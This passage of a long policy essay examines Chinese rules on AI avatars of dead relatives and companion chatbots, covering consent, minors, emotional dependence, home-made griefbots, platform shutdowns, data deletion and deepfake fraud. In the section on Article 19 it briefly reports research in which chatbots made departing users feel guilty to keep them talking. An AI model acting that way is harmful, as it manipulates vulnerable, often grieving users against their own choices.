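The companion rules could have stopped such calls more directly. Their December 2025 draft barred providers from offering any service that simulated an elderly user's relatives or other people with a specific relationship to the user, with no exception for consent. The final text, which the CAC and four other departments issued on 10 April 2026, dropped the ban. Its Article 15 only requires providers to guide elderly people in healthy use, display safety warnings prominently, respond promptly to their questions and requests for help, and protect their legal rights.

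The regulators tightened the rules for children at the same time:

| | December 2025 draft | Final companion rules |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated relatives for elderly users | Banned | No ban, but the provider must give guidance and prominent warnings |
| Simulated relatives for minors | No specific ban, but a guardian must consent to emotional companionship | Banned |
| A user who clearly threatens suicide | A human takes over the conversation, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider must intervene, for example by offering help, and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
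| Two hours of continuous use | Reminder to pause | Reminder to watch the time, repeated every two hours |

The CAC doesn't appear to have explained why it dropped the ban on simulating old people's relatives. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reported heated discussion of the draft among people who work on AI in China, but it covered much more than this clause. The ban also fit poorly with the draft's encouragement of AI companionship for the elderly, which the final text keeps.

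Dropping the ban was probably right. Chinese law generally counts people as elderly from the age of 60. Zhang Xinyu, at 47, would have had 13 years with her father's avatar before a provider had to take it away, however well she understood what it was. A widow of 75 could never have had one of her husband. The ban would have protected old people from deception by treating all of them as unable to understand the product. Chen Bing warns that criminals could use digital humans to cheat the elderly. The ban might have made such fraud a little harder, but fraudsters are unlikely to obey a rule about companion services.

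The final text still makes it hard to legally deceive someone the way the mother was deceived. Article 18 requires a provider to take effective measures to make users aware that they are dealing with an AI service and not a natural person. Article 12 requires the provider to sign a service agreement with the user and collect the user's age and an emergency contact. A provider cannot meet these requirements if the user thinks she is answering a call from her son.

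A regulator should treat the mother as the user, regardless of who paid, because the warnings about the risks of AI companionship are there to protect the person who might be misled or become attached, and on these calls that was the mother. A company might argue that the grandson was the user because he placed the order, but it could then warn him and never warn her.

The use of a live performer makes it harder to tell whether the companion rules apply. They cover services that use AI to simulate someone's personality, way of thinking and style of communication in a continuing emotional interaction. According to CGTN, software supplied the face and voice while Zhang supplied the personality, so a company could argue that the rules don't apply. The notice in Article 18 would also have been partly false, because the mother was talking to a natural person, though not the one she saw. The CAC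 draft handles this better because its label doesn't depend on who is speaking. If a language model wrote the replies, the companion rules would clearly apply.

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists penalties that match those in the CAC draft. The highest fines are for violations that endanger someone's life or health and cause harm. They might apply if discovering the truth caused a heart attack.

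### A child who has lost a parent

Article 14 of the companion rules bars providers from offering minors virtual relatives, virtual partners or any other virtual intimate relationship. Reuters reported that the CAC draft would also ban "virtual intimate relationships" for anyone under 18. A parent or guardian can consent to other human-like services for a child under 14, but not to a virtual relative for a minor of any age.

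Suppose a ten-year-old girl has lost her mother, and her father wants Super Brain to make an avatar of her mother that the girl can talk to after school. The avatar would be a virtual relative in the ordinary sense, and the article's ban does not distinguish between an invented mother and a likeness of a real one. A provider that offered a child a continuing relationship of that kind would now be breaking the rules, even if Zhang Zewei is right that such avatars have helped children. The father's consent or a psychologist's recommendation would not make it legal.

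The people who defended the ban were mostly thinking about virtual partners. *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务* (2026), a People's Daily Online commentary, warns that these partners keep children in a comfort zone, waste their study time and weaken their social skills, and it also mentions hidden sexual and violent content. These are good reasons to keep a 13-year-old away from an AI boyfriend, but they apply much less to a bereaved child, whose father would choose the avatar and could sit beside her while she used it.

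A better argument for including dead parents in the ban is that a young child may not understand that death is permanent, and an avatar of the child's mother that answers every afternoon could make this harder to learn. The ban also prevents families from using an avatar to hide a death from a child, as some of Super Brain's clients wanted to do. The case for the ban is very strong when, for example, a six-year-old boy thinks his dead father is working abroad.

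It is weaker for a girl of 17 who knows what the avatar is and can order one herself when she turns 18. Requiring a guardian's consent and a professional's involvement for older teenagers would suit her better than a complete ban. But nobody has good evidence on how either child would fare, and a regulator that has to choose without it can reasonably be stricter with children than with adults.

Families still have some options. The rules cover only continuing emotional interaction, so they should allow a short film in which a dead mother wishes her daughter a happy birthday. A chatbot that talks about the mother in the third person, like the archivist in the Colorado study, probably isn't a virtual relative, although a guardian would have to consent if the child was under 14 and the service offered emotional support. The father could also open an account in his own name and let his daughter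 use it. Providers must take effective measures to identify minors, but they would struggle to spot a child on a parent's account.

### The rules on emotional dependence

Adults may have a virtual relative, but the companion rules limit how a provider can run the service. The rules ban pandering to users until they become dependent, and Article 10 also forbids providers from making it a goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. If a provider notices signs of excessive dependence, it must use a pop-up or an equally prominent notice to remind the user that AI generates the replies. The rules also require a reminder for anyone who uses the service continuously for two hours, although Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) describes this as a measure for users who seem addicted.

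Duan and colleagues think that users who clearly know they are talking to a machine are much less likely to become dependent on it. That may be true of a stranger's voice on a companion app, but it is less convincing for the bereaved. Luo Mengmeng knew that her AI grandfather was software and still dreaded losing him. The two-hour reminder would also miss many of the people it is meant to protect, such as a mourner who talks to her husband's avatar for 20 minutes every night and to nobody else all day.

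Article 19 may help her more. When a user asks to leave, by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must stop the service promptly and can't prolong the conversation to keep the user there. In the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), the researcher Xin Yanyan cites foreign research in which chatbots made departing users feel guilty to keep them talking. Users would find it far harder to resist a plea not to hang up if they heard it in a dead mother's voice.

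In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), Xin compares the Chinese draft with laws in New York and California. She finds that the American approach lets adults decide what kind of artificial relationship they want and intervenes mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, while the Chinese approach starts from the user's vulnerability and tries to protect real social relationships. A supporter of the American approach could object to a Chinese official deciding that a widow talks to her husband's avatar too much, but the family in Shandong couldn't defend themselves with that objection, because the mother never chose an artificial relationship.

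The legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026) that the final rules define their main concepts poorly, leave it unclear which companies they regulate and identify vulnerable people by a single criterion. They propose considering a user's mental state as well. This would matter to mourners because the rules now give special protections only to the young and the old, so a 45-year-old man whose wife died last month gets none of them.

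But the provider has to know about his mental state before it can act on it. Xin considers it unsettled how far such intervention should go, because a platform that protects its users must also pay attention to their condition. On a companion app, that could mean software scanning everything a man tells the avatar of his dead wife. A firm that builds each avatar to order could be less intrusive. Super Brain already collects details of the dead person's life from the family, and it could also ask them how recent the death was, who will be talking to the avatar and whether that person knows about the death.

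## A father recreated at home in three hours, and other cases the draft may not reach

A rule that makes companies question their customers has no effect when someone builds an avatar without a company. One night in March 2026, Xue Hanlin, a graduate student in AI at Peking University, built an agent of his dead father by himself in a little over three hours. The agent was a chatbot set up with a character and a memory.

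### What Xue built

Xue's father, a teacher in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang, died of a heart attack in May 2021, aged 43. Xue was 21 and away at university, and he couldn't cry at the funeral. According to 黄, Xue got the idea for the agent when he rewatched *Her*, a film about a man's relationship with an AI operating system.

He had already built a companion agent for his research. The slowest step was exporting his WeChat chat history, which took nearly two hours. While he waited, he connected the agent to a cloned voice and a real-time digital human. Then he imported more than 3,000 messages with his father. He had not opened them since his father died, and had forgotten what his father sounded like until he played the voice messages.

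Shortly after five in the morning, Xue typed, "What are you doing, Dad?" The agent answered that it was lying down reading a novel, and added a grinning emoji. Xue told it that his father had died in 2021 and now existed as an AI. The agent replied that it didn't know what to say, then asked how Xue's mother was. When Xue wrote that he missed his father, the agent told him in north-eastern dialect not to make a fuss, and Xue cried more than he had when his father died.

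Xue's mother saw screenshots when she got up and asked when she could talk to his father too. Xue later asked her for his father's phone, almost the only belonging of his that she hadn't burned, and used it to make a second version. This one mentioned his father's friends and was closer to the real man, but Xue didn't like it because he had wanted the man he knew at home. "This isn't the father I know," he said. He stopped talking to the agent, though he keeps it in a metal box about the size of a stack of CDs and says he can go back whenever he needs to. He also says that making it let him finish saying goodbye.

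Xue gave up the more accurate copy, though Huang's argument about dependence implies that it should have been harder to give up. Xue is only one man, had five years to grieve, and knew exactly how the program worked, so his case doesn't refute Huang. But it suggests that mourners may want a particular side of someone more than the whole person.

Xue told the story in a video on social media. Some viewers were moved, others had doubts, and a few offered him tens of thousands of yuan to recreate their own relatives. In *AI“复活”逝者要有清晰边界*, the commentator Chen Wenjie (2026) wrote that Xue's restraint in stopping deserved more thought than the recreation itself.

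### Whether a private agent counts

The CAC draft would almost certainly not cover Xue's agent, even with the digital human attached. It applies only to services offered to the public in China, and Xue did not offer his agent to anyone, except perhaps his mother. The consent requirement in Article 7 applies to individuals as well as organisations, but only if they offer such a service.

Most of the other rules have similar limits. The companion rules also cover only services for the public, according to the scope quoted in Southern Metropolis Daily's *元宝、豆包、千问下线智能体功能* (2026). The deep synthesis rules apply to people who provide internet information services. Article 72 of the Personal Information Protection Law exempts anyone who handles personal information for personal or family affairs. That exemption probably also removes the relatives' right of deletion, so if Xue's grandfather hated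 the agent, he couldn't use Article 49 to make Xue erase the messages.

That leaves the Civil Code, where Article 994 has no exemption for things people do at home. A relative would still have to show harm to one of the dead man's protected interests. Xue could also point to the exception in Article 1020 for personal study and art appreciation, although talking to an avatar of one's father doesn't clearly count as either.

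One favour for a friend might still be private, but if Xue had accepted the viewers' money and taken orders from any stranger, he would have been offering a service to the public, even if he worked from a student dormitory. He would then have been a provider under the draft and would have needed consent for every face and voice he copied.

Few mourners can do what Xue did, and most "home-made" copies depend on a company's service. A woman named Yiyi told her story in the comments under Xue's video. Her mother had died of cancer in October 2024. Two months later, Yiyi uploaded their chat history and more than ten photographs to a small app that clones relatives' voices. It took a few minutes, and keeping the conversations cost 5 yuan a month. For a time she talked to the copy almost every night.

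Yiyi mourned as privately as Xue did, but her app's operator sells to the public, so the draft could apply to it if the copy had a human appearance. Yiyi also posted on the app's social feed, which could make her a service user. Even Xue's agent might involve a regulated company. If his voice cloning or digital human ran on another firm's cloud service, that firm would have to consider whether it needed consent to use the father's voice and face. Regulators can therefore influence much private copying through the tools people buy, without examining what anyone does at home.

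### Copies with no face

Li Hui's father left home when she was a child, and they met only once every few years until he died in a car accident in 2015. During a lunch break at work, she set up an agent and gave it three facts: he was her father, he had died in the accident, and he called her by her childhood name. She used no photograph or recording. 澎湃新闻 reports that the agent sent the first message, calling her "Huihui", and that she wept at her desk. She told it that she had bought a flat, married and had a child.

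The draft's definition requires a human appearance, so a text-only agent like this one falls outside it. An agent with a profile picture is a harder case. Another woman in the article, Lin Yue, stared for half a minute at the picture she had chosen for the agent based on her dead boyfriend. A regulator could call that picture an appearance, but then a user could avoid the draft by choosing one that doesn't show a person. The definition is better read as requiring a figure that represents the person in the conversation, which a thumbnail beside a text box doesn't do.

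The companion rules fill part of the gap because they expressly cover emotional interaction by text, image, audio or video. But they protect the person talking to the avatar and don't address whether the dead man agreed to it, so his interests depend on the Civil Code and, where a platform processes his data, the Personal Information Protection Law.

This seems tolerable for Li Hui's father, since no one else could have recognised him from three facts and the language model invented nearly everything he said. It seems less tolerable for a text-only agent trained on 3,000 private messages. Such an agent can repeat a man's jokes, describe his illnesses and give his opinions of his relatives, yet it would escape the draft's consent rule because it has no face.

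A voice-only copy also lacks the human appearance that the draft requires. None of the standard voices sounded like Luo Mengmeng's grandfather, so she sent his saved voice messages to a seller on the shopping site Taobao, who cloned his voice for her agent. The deep synthesis rules and the Civil Code already cover cloned voices. Luo's private purpose wouldn't exempt the seller, who was running a business, though the question of who can consent for a dead man arises here too.

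The omission matters most for deception. A company could avoid the permanent "digital human" label by switching from video calls to telephone calls. An old woman with poor eyesight might find a phone call from an imitation of her son just as convincing. If software generated the replies, the companion rules would still require the company to make clear that she was talking to an AI, and the labelling rules require an audible notice in synthetic speech regardless. The CAC could close most of this gap by extending the draft's consent rule to any recognisable imitation of a real person, with or without a face.

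### Copies with a body

The draft defines a digital human as existing in a non-physical world, which seems to exclude robots. In July 2026 several foreign outlets reported that Chinese families might soon buy robot copies of their dead. Life.ru's *В Китае хотят заменять умерших людей роботами* (2026) described machines that would reproduce a person's looks, voice and habits from family photographs, videos and phone calls, but named no company. *Цифровое утешение* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, reported that Chinese inventors had already created such androids.

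The company behind the idea appears to be UBTech, a robot maker in Shenzhen. It launched a life-sized companion robot called the U1 on 30 June 2026, days before the Russian reports. Ulanoff (2026) writes in *UBTech just introduced its first full-size Ultra-Bionic humanoid robot* that the firm wants to make replicas of loved ones, and that the U1 could "eventually" be configured to look like someone who has died. There seems to be no documented case of UBTech, or anyone else in China, delivering a robot copy of a specific dead person, so Izvestia's claim is probably exaggerated.

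The U1 is a real robot, with silicone skin and what Chang (2026), in *UBTech launches lifelike humanoid robots built for companionship in China*, calls emotional AI. Global Times' *Chinese tech firm unveils ‘robot companion’* (2026) reports that the top version costs 990,000 yuan and that only adults may buy or use any version. According to the business news outlet Yicai's *仿生机器人订单超预期* (2026), UBTech took 13,361 advance orders, although buyers still had to pay the balance in mid-July. The models on show looked like comic-book characters. The robot does no housework, and it costs many times more than anything Super Brain sells.

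If a company built a robot of somebody's dead husband, other laws would apply. Zhu Junchao, a lawyer quoted by Yicai, argues that a robot is only the carrier of a service. He thinks the companion rules will very probably cover a robot that has a language model inside, remembers its owner's preferences and forms a lasting relationship like that of a lover or relative. He adds that a lifelike body makes it easier to confuse the AI with a real person. His argument is convincing because the rules are about the interaction and don't mention a screen.

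The Civil Code is clearer still. Article 1018 defines a likeness as a recognisable image of a person on some medium and lists sculpture as an example. A silicone face modelled on the dead man is therefore a likeness, and his close relatives could sue under Article 994 if it harmed his interests. The draft would also require consent in advance. It makes little sense to require consent for a face on a tablet but not for the same face on a robot in the living room, where visiting grandchildren will meet it whether or not their parents approve. If the robot came with an app that showed him on a phone, the draft would presumably cover the app.

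### Why Doubao ended its personas

Luo used Doubao, a chatbot run by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to create a character based on her grandfather. The app let users create characters by describing them, so she typed in his temperament and habits. In early July 2026 ByteDance announced that it would close the feature on 15 July. Just after midnight that day, Luo sent the word "Grandpa". A red exclamation mark appeared, with a notice that the agent was now private and couldn't receive messages.

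Most of Li and Lan's interviewees had also used Doubao to recreate a dead person. But most of the published complaints came from people with invented companions. The Straits Times' *China wrestling with AI limits as tech gets more human-like* (2026) describes a woman in Tianjin who wrote a memorial to the "AI husband" she had talked to for two years. She wrote that he wasn't real, but that "a string of code has given me the greatest emotional support".

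Other users told Yicai that the company should have charged for the service or checked users' identities to keep children out, instead of closing it for everyone.

ByteDance cited a "product function adjustment", according to 钛媒体's *豆包：智能体功能将于7月15日下线* (2026). Its notice gave users until 15 October to save their conversations. Alibaba closed the same feature on its chatbot Qianwen, also on 15 July. 羊城晚报's *豆包、千问：7月15日，智能体功能将下线* (2026) reports that Alibaba planned to remove human-like and user-made agents on 10 July, citing "upgrade and maintenance". Tencent had already closed the agents on its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June.

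None of these explanations includes the companion rules, which took effect on 15 July, but three rivals are unlikely to have dropped the same feature within about two weeks by coincidence. Unnamed analysts told Yicai that the companies closed the features to comply, because the operator of a general chatbot couldn't review a huge number of user-made characters to the required standard. The government had promised to supervise services according to their risk but hadn't yet published the detailed criteria, which gave cautious companies another reason to withdraw.

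There may also have been a commercial reason. According to an analysis reported by Bao Yilong (2026) in *豆包、千问：将下线智能体功能*, such characters use a lot of computing power on frequent small talk and earn very little. The companies also removed agents that served as work tools, which the companion rules exempt when they involve no continuing emotional interaction. They may have done this to save money, or they may have found it easier to close everything than to sort millions of agents into two groups.

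The rules very probably determined the date. They did not require ByteDance to stop offering virtual relatives to adults, and it didn't stop. Its notice directed users to another of its apps, Maoxiang, where they could create new characters. For Luo, that meant building her grandfather again, with no assurance that he would seem the same. Xue didn't have this problem because he kept his father's avatar on a device at home. If platforms keep withdrawing avatars, mourners who can program will have good reason to do as he did, and almost no rule covers copies made that way.

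### Whether to leave private mourning alone

Xue's agent deceived nobody and made no money. To enforce a consent rule against him, officials would have to find out what a grieving man keeps on his computer at home, a far greater intrusion than anything he did. Many of a provider's duties would also be absurd for him, such as having to remind himself every two hours that he is talking to his own program. An essay in Sixth Tone, *AI ‘Ghostbots’ Update China’s Relationship With the Dead* (2025), makes the familiar comparison with photographs and mementoes, which people can keep without a licence.

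Chen Wenjie says that using AI within the family, as far as necessary, is mostly a matter of how people choose to mourn, but that a copy someone spreads in public or profits from also affects the dead person's dignity, other relatives' feelings and the public interest.

This line leaves out harms that happen inside families. In 2024 文汇报 warned that the privacy of the data needs protection even when a relative makes the request. Xue's father had never given his son his phone. Its contents turned out to be harmless. They showed that he loved billiards and that, two months before he died, he had asked about shipping an old Suzuki motorcycle, the same model Xue later searched for in his memory. Another man's phone might reveal debts, an affair or things his friends had told him in confidence.

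A son can learn his father's secrets by reading his phone, without any AI. But an agent can also repeat them to his mother, or misinterpret an ambiguous message and confess, in her husband's voice, to an affair that never happened. Because the agent was made at home, she would have no company to complain to. And if a lonely user told such an agent that he wanted to die, no provider would notice and call someone.

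Other relatives may not know that the copy exists. Sixth Tone's *Looking for Closure, a Grandson Built a Ghost in the Machine* describes Yu Jialin, a 29-year-old software engineer who spent weeks recreating his grandfather to make amends and say goodbye, and who hadn't told his parents. One of them was the grandfather's child and had a stronger claim under Article 994 than Yu did. Still, it is hard to see how Yu's silence harmed them while he used the program alone. They might have been upset to learn of it, but he was entitled to mourn that way.

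A home-made copy can harm one widow as much as a commercial one, but it usually reaches far fewer people than the videos of Qiao Renliang did. That smaller reach is a reason to leave solitary use alone and to rely on lawsuits when somebody shows the copy to others and does damage, but the dead person's own wishes should still count. A father's written refusal may stop a company under Article 49 of the Personal Information Protection Law, but that law exempts family affairs, so the refusal probably has no force under it against a daughter who makes the copy herself. A short addition to the Civil Code could make a written refusal binding on relatives too, and let any close relative enforce it. Officials wouldn't have to inspect anyone's computer, because the rule would be enforced only when someone in the family complained.

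## What happens to a dead person's data when it is misused or the company closes

Xue keeps his father's agent on a device at home, so no company can take it away. But most people who talk to an avatar of a dead person depend on a company's servers. Customers of HereAfter AI, an American service, faced its shutdown in July 2026.

### HereAfter and StoryFile

HereAfter grew out of a family project, according to *用AI“复活”家人，似乎不是个好生意* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. In 2016 James Vlahos learned that his father had advanced lung cancer and began recording his stories. He used the 91,970-word transcript to build a "Dadbot" that the family could talk to on their phones. A few weeks after his father died in 2017, Vlahos's seven-year-old son asked to chat with it again. Vlahos co-founded HereAfter two years later so that other families could buy something similar.

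HereAfter's app recorded people's memories and later played them back in answer to relatives' questions. A recording plan cost $3.99 to $7.99 a month, or $199.99 once, and HereAfter told people who chose the single payment that they would "never pay again". It also promised that if it ever had to shut down, every customer would be able to download the recordings.

HereAfter's website notice, *It's time for us to say goodbye*, tells account holders to send an email if they want the recordings. It sets no deadline and doesn't mention the photographs that customers uploaded. The old sales page, with a button for a free trial, is still there below the notice.

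A family has to hear about HereAfter's closure before it can write in for the recordings, and one that opens the app only on the anniversary of a death could easily miss the notice. The paid account covered the person who recorded the memories, while children and grandchildren listened through their own free accounts. Once that person has died, the relatives who want the recordings may not be the customer on file, and HereAfter doesn't explain whether a listener can request them.

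Those who do write in should get audio files of their relative's own voice. They can no longer ask a question and hear an answer, but the loss is limited because the files contain everything the app could play. A customer of a service that generates new replies would lose much more. If Super Brain closed and returned what Zhang Xinyu had supplied, she would have only the photographs and recordings she started with.

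*Synthetic afterlives* (Kidd and Nieto McAvoy, 2025) helps explain the difference. It examines how four such services, including HereAfter, archive memories and regenerate them by algorithm. A company can return the archive, but it can't easily hand over the system that regenerates the memories, because that system depends on software the company may only rent. Even if it gave Zhang the part of the model trained on her father, that part would work only with the general model underneath.

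She could take the files to another company, but its avatar would probably talk differently and wouldn't remember her conversations with the old one. Melissa Lunardini, chief clinical officer of the grief support service Help Texts, has said users who lose access may feel they have lost the person again.

StoryFile, another American company, films people answering questions and later plays the clip that best fits a viewer's question. It came close to closing in May 2024, when it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises its debts. Westfair Online reported that StoryFile had $1.5 million in assets and $10.5 million in liabilities, though 虎嗅网 gives lower ranges for both. James Fong, the interim chief executive, told the court that the company had "continued to hemorrhage cash". It owed about $4.5 million to unsecured creditors, who have no claim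 on any particular asset, including $150,000 for refunds.

Fong told the press that StoryFile was setting up a backup system so that families could still access all their material if the company failed. StoryFile survived, and in May 2026 it announced a digital double of the technology journalist Kara Swisher for CNN. No family is known to have lost its recordings. But the company was arranging the backup only after it had run out of money, when it could hardly afford a new expense.

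No Chinese maker of avatars of the dead seems to have had a comparable public collapse. The nearest equivalent is when ByteDance withdrew Doubao's user-made characters and gave people three months to save their conversations. Luo Mengmeng could keep a transcript of what her AI grandfather had told her, but she couldn't ask him anything else. Most Chinese companies that specialize in these avatars started around 2023 and earn little, so some will probably close.

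### What the company has on file

Start-ups build avatars of dead people from emails, photographs and voice recordings, as CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* reported in July 2026. A Chinese company that makes a conversational avatar usually also holds the family's interview answers and whatever the mourner tells the avatar.

| What the company holds | Does the family have another copy? | Whom it concerns |
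|---|---|---|
| Photographs, videos and voice messages | Usually | The dead person |
| Old chats | Usually, if someone kept the phone | The dead person and everyone who wrote to them |
| Interview or questionnaire answers | Seldom | The whole family |
| Cloned voice, animated face and trained model | No | The dead person |
| Conversations with the avatar | Only if the user saved them | The mourner |

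The last row may contain the most private material. A widow might tell her husband's avatar about her debts, her health or a quarrel with their son, and might speak more freely because she thinks the conversation is private. Because she is alive, the Personal Information Protection Law gives her rights of her own over what she said. She can demand a copy or have it deleted without proving that she is entitled to act for her husband.

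According to Guo, the companion rules already forbid services from generating content that coaxes private or personal information out of users. An avatar that asked the widow for her bank details would break that rule, but the rule doesn't cover the many things she would volunteer.

In his commentary on the draft, Chen Bing lists excessive data collection among the dangers of digital humans, along with leaks and misuse for profit. The usual remedy is to collect only what a service needs, and this principle appears in *信息安全 虚拟数字人安全技术要求*, a draft Beijing standard on digital human security that the city's police proposed. It is easy to apply to a customer service assistant, which doesn't need anyone's medical history, but much harder to apply to a copy of somebody's father, because almost any information about him could make the copy better. Xue's second version of his father, built from data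 on the father's phone, was more accurate because it contained things his father hadn't told him.

### What it takes to delete an avatar

Article 47 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires a company to delete personal information without being asked when it has achieved the purpose for which it collected the data or no longer needs the data for that purpose, when it stops providing the service, when the storage period ends, when the person withdraws consent, or when it has handled the data unlawfully. If the company doesn't act, the person can demand deletion. The CAC draft would repeat the company's duty to delete data when someone withdraws consent to a digital human.

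The company's own duty regarding a dead person's data depends on whether the data still counts as personal information, which is disputed and also affects consent. Relatives are in a stronger legal position because Article 49 expressly lets them ask for deletion.

If the company agrees to delete the father's avatar, it has to erase the original files and their backups, the cloned voice, the facial animation data and the notes from the family interview. If it trained a small add-on to a general language model, it can delete the add-on and keep the general model. It also has to ask its suppliers to delete their copies, since one firm may store the voice and another the conversations. Neither the company nor its suppliers can recall a clip that a cousin has already posted on Weibo.

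Deletion gets much harder if the company used the father's recordings, along with thousands of others, to improve a voice model it sells to everyone. His voice has then slightly changed a very large number of the model's internal values, or parameters, so an engineer can't remove it by deleting a file. Retraining the model without him would work, but it would cost far more than his daughter ever paid. Researchers have methods for making a model "unlearn" particular data, but these are imperfect and hard to verify.

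Article 47 lets the company keep storing data that is technically difficult to delete, but the company must stop using it in any other way. This exception makes sense for a backup tape but much less sense for a shared model, because the company can't stop using one person's contribution without switching the model off. Huang Chunlin advises retailers to settle in the contract what happens to old material and model parameters when a performer's permission ends. Families would benefit from the same clause, or even more from a promise that the company won't put their recordings into a shared model.

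The Beijing standard goes further than Article 47 on how data must be deleted. Once the service stops, the company would have to erase all of the digital human's training, annotation and configuration data so that nobody could restore it. The company would also have to record who deleted what, when and how, then check with specialist tools that nothing was left. This would strongly protect against someone recovering the data from a resold hard drive.

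But neither the Beijing standard nor Article 47 requires the company to offer the family a copy first. If a man has lost his phone and the only surviving recordings of his mother are the ones he uploaded, the company could delete them the day after it closed and still comply with the Beijing standard. HereAfter's customers were better off because the company still had the recordings when they wrote in. Close relatives can use their right to copy the data only while it still exists, so a closing company should have to notify them and give them time to copy it.

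Many families would want something between deletion and permanent storage. A daughter who no longer wishes to talk to the avatar may still want the voice messages, and may not be ready to have the avatar destroyed. She may also dislike the thought of a company keeping her father's face and private letters on its server for 40 years. Xue managed this quite well by keeping the agent in a box and not talking to it. A company could offer something similar by switching off the avatar, giving the family an encrypted copy and deleting its own. The family would have to look after the copy, and a future computer might not be able to run the avatar, but the recordings would last.

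### Fraud and identity checks

An avatar that convinces a dead man's family would also be useful to a thief. The company's file on him contains his face, his cloned voice, his turns of phrase and the pet names he used for his children, and it shows which of his relatives is grieving.

The best-known Chinese cases of this sort of fraud involve living people. In 2023, police in Baotou, Inner Mongolia, reported that a fraudster had video-called a businessman using a copy of his friend's face and voice. The businessman transferred 4.3 million yuan within ten minutes. He discovered the fraud when he phoned the real friend, and the banks stopped about 3.4 million yuan of the transfer.

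A dead person can't answer the phone and expose the fraud, but he is harder to impersonate because people who know he's dead won't believe the call. The danger is greatest for acquaintances who haven't heard about the death, or for someone like the mother in Shandong whose family has hidden it from her. A thief who took over an existing avatar might be even more successful. A widow who talks to her husband's avatar every night knows that it's an avatar, but she might still move her savings to another account if it told her to.

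Fraud is a crime in China regardless of the tools used, and the companion rules forbid providers from manipulating users' emotions to make them take unreasonable decisions. Huang Chunlin reports that the CAC draft would also forbid the use of digital humans for telecom fraud. These prohibitions will not deter a thief, so the most important duties are those on the company that holds the data. Article 14 of the draft would require providers and service users to handle data only for specific purposes, obtain it from lawful sources, and store and transmit it securely enough to prevent leaks and improper use.

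That article mostly repeats what the Personal Information Protection Law already requires. It doesn't appear to limit how long a company may keep a dead person's voice, even though deleting the file would prevent it from being stolen from the company later. A firm that makes a 30-second video for a wedding has no obvious reason to keep the cloned voice a year later.

Another fear is that criminals could use a dead person's face or voice to pass recognition checks. Reports from Shanghai in 2021 described two people who bought photographs and identity details, animated the faces and fooled a face recognition system used by the tax authorities. They issued false invoices worth more than 500 million yuan. The scheme did not depend on the people in the photographs being dead, but it used essentially the same method as the talking photos that online shops now sell for 10 yuan.

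In 2019, a man in Xiamen reportedly held a phone up to his dead girlfriend's face to apply for a loan in her name. He was suspected of killing her. The lending app required a blink, and the lender's staff became suspicious when she didn't blink. An avatar can blink, so it might pass that check. Newer systems check for subtler signs of a living person, but people trying to defeat them try to fake those too.

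This kind of fraud is harder once the family has reported the death, because a bank that checks the official register should refuse a dead customer. It is easier before then, and the fraudster may be a relative. Many Chinese pensioners confirm each year that they're alive by scanning their faces with a phone. A son who wanted to keep collecting his dead father's pension could pretend to order an avatar out of grief, then use it to try to pass the scan. Requiring the family's consent would not prevent this.

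GDN Online reports that the draft would ban using digital humans to get past identity checks. According to Ma, a provider that discovers a serious risk would have to suspend or end the service at once, deregister the digital human and remove its effects. This is the right response to a digital human posing as a tax official, but it could be unfair to the bereaved. If a thief copied a father's avatar and used the copy to cheat a bank, the company might have to deregister the original, and his daughter would lose it. The final version should let a company secure the account and restore the avatar when the family had nothing to do with the crime.

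### Resale and training

A failing company's only valuable assets may be its software and its customers' data. HereAfter's answer to whether it would sell personal information was "Nope. Never." But a company can keep that promise only while it controls its assets, and in a bankruptcy its creditors and a court also have a say in what happens to them.

In September 2024, the office that oversees American bankruptcies asked a judge to reject StoryFile's bidding procedures for a likely sale of virtually all its assets, according to *US Trustee Challenges AI Video Co. StoryFile's Sale Plans* (Lever, 2024). A buyer might have wanted the technology, the museum contracts or the filmed interviews. American law requires a court to appoint a privacy ombudsman when a bankrupt company wants to sell personal data in breach of its own privacy policy. The rule followed an attempt by Toysmart, a failed online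 toy shop, to sell its customer list, which is much less intimate than a dying man's recorded memories. The ombudsman advises the judge but can't veto the sale.

Under Article 22 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, a company that transfers personal information because of a merger, dissolution or bankruptcy must tell the people concerned who will receive it. The recipient takes over the company's duties and must ask for consent again if it wants to use the data for a new purpose. This protects Zhang Xinyu's own conversations fairly well. But the person the company would have to notify about her father's voice recordings is dead, and his relatives have no clear right to be told about a sale. They can't ask the buyer to delete the recordings if they don't know who the buyer is.

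Using recordings to train AI is a less visible kind of misuse. Family recordings contain people laughing, arguing and speaking in dialect, which could be very useful to a company building a general voice model. Living people have begun to object to their voices being used this way. Legal Daily's *为数字角色“建档”破解商业化监管溯源难题* (2026) reports that in March 2026, more than 20 voice actors at a well-known Chinese dubbing company issued a joint statement against AI "voice theft". They forbade anyone to collect their voices for training, or to generate audio that closely resembled them, without permission. Other well-known voice actors then made similar statements.

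The actors noticed because viewers had been commenting under AI-made dramas that a character sounded just like a particular performer. Strangers wouldn't recognise the voice of a retired machinist from Shenyang in a navigation app. His daughter might if she happened to hear it, but a general model blends so many voices that his may not be recognisable, so it's unclear how she would find out.

The law offers more protection on paper than in practice. A company that collected recordings to make one avatar needs fresh consent to use them for something else, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI require consent or another legal basis for personal information in training data. Article 14 of the draft would separately limit use of the data to a specific purpose. Uncertainty about who consents for the dead complicates all of these rules, and none is easy to enforce without inspecting the company's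 training data, which a regulator could do but a bereaved family can't.

### Retiring an avatar

The best-known proposals for ending an avatar come from *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024), by Cambridge researchers Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska. They distinguish the person whose data goes into the avatar, the person who inherits or controls that data, and the person who talks to the avatar. They argue that consent from the person whose data is used isn't enough, because the person who talks to the avatar can be harmed too.

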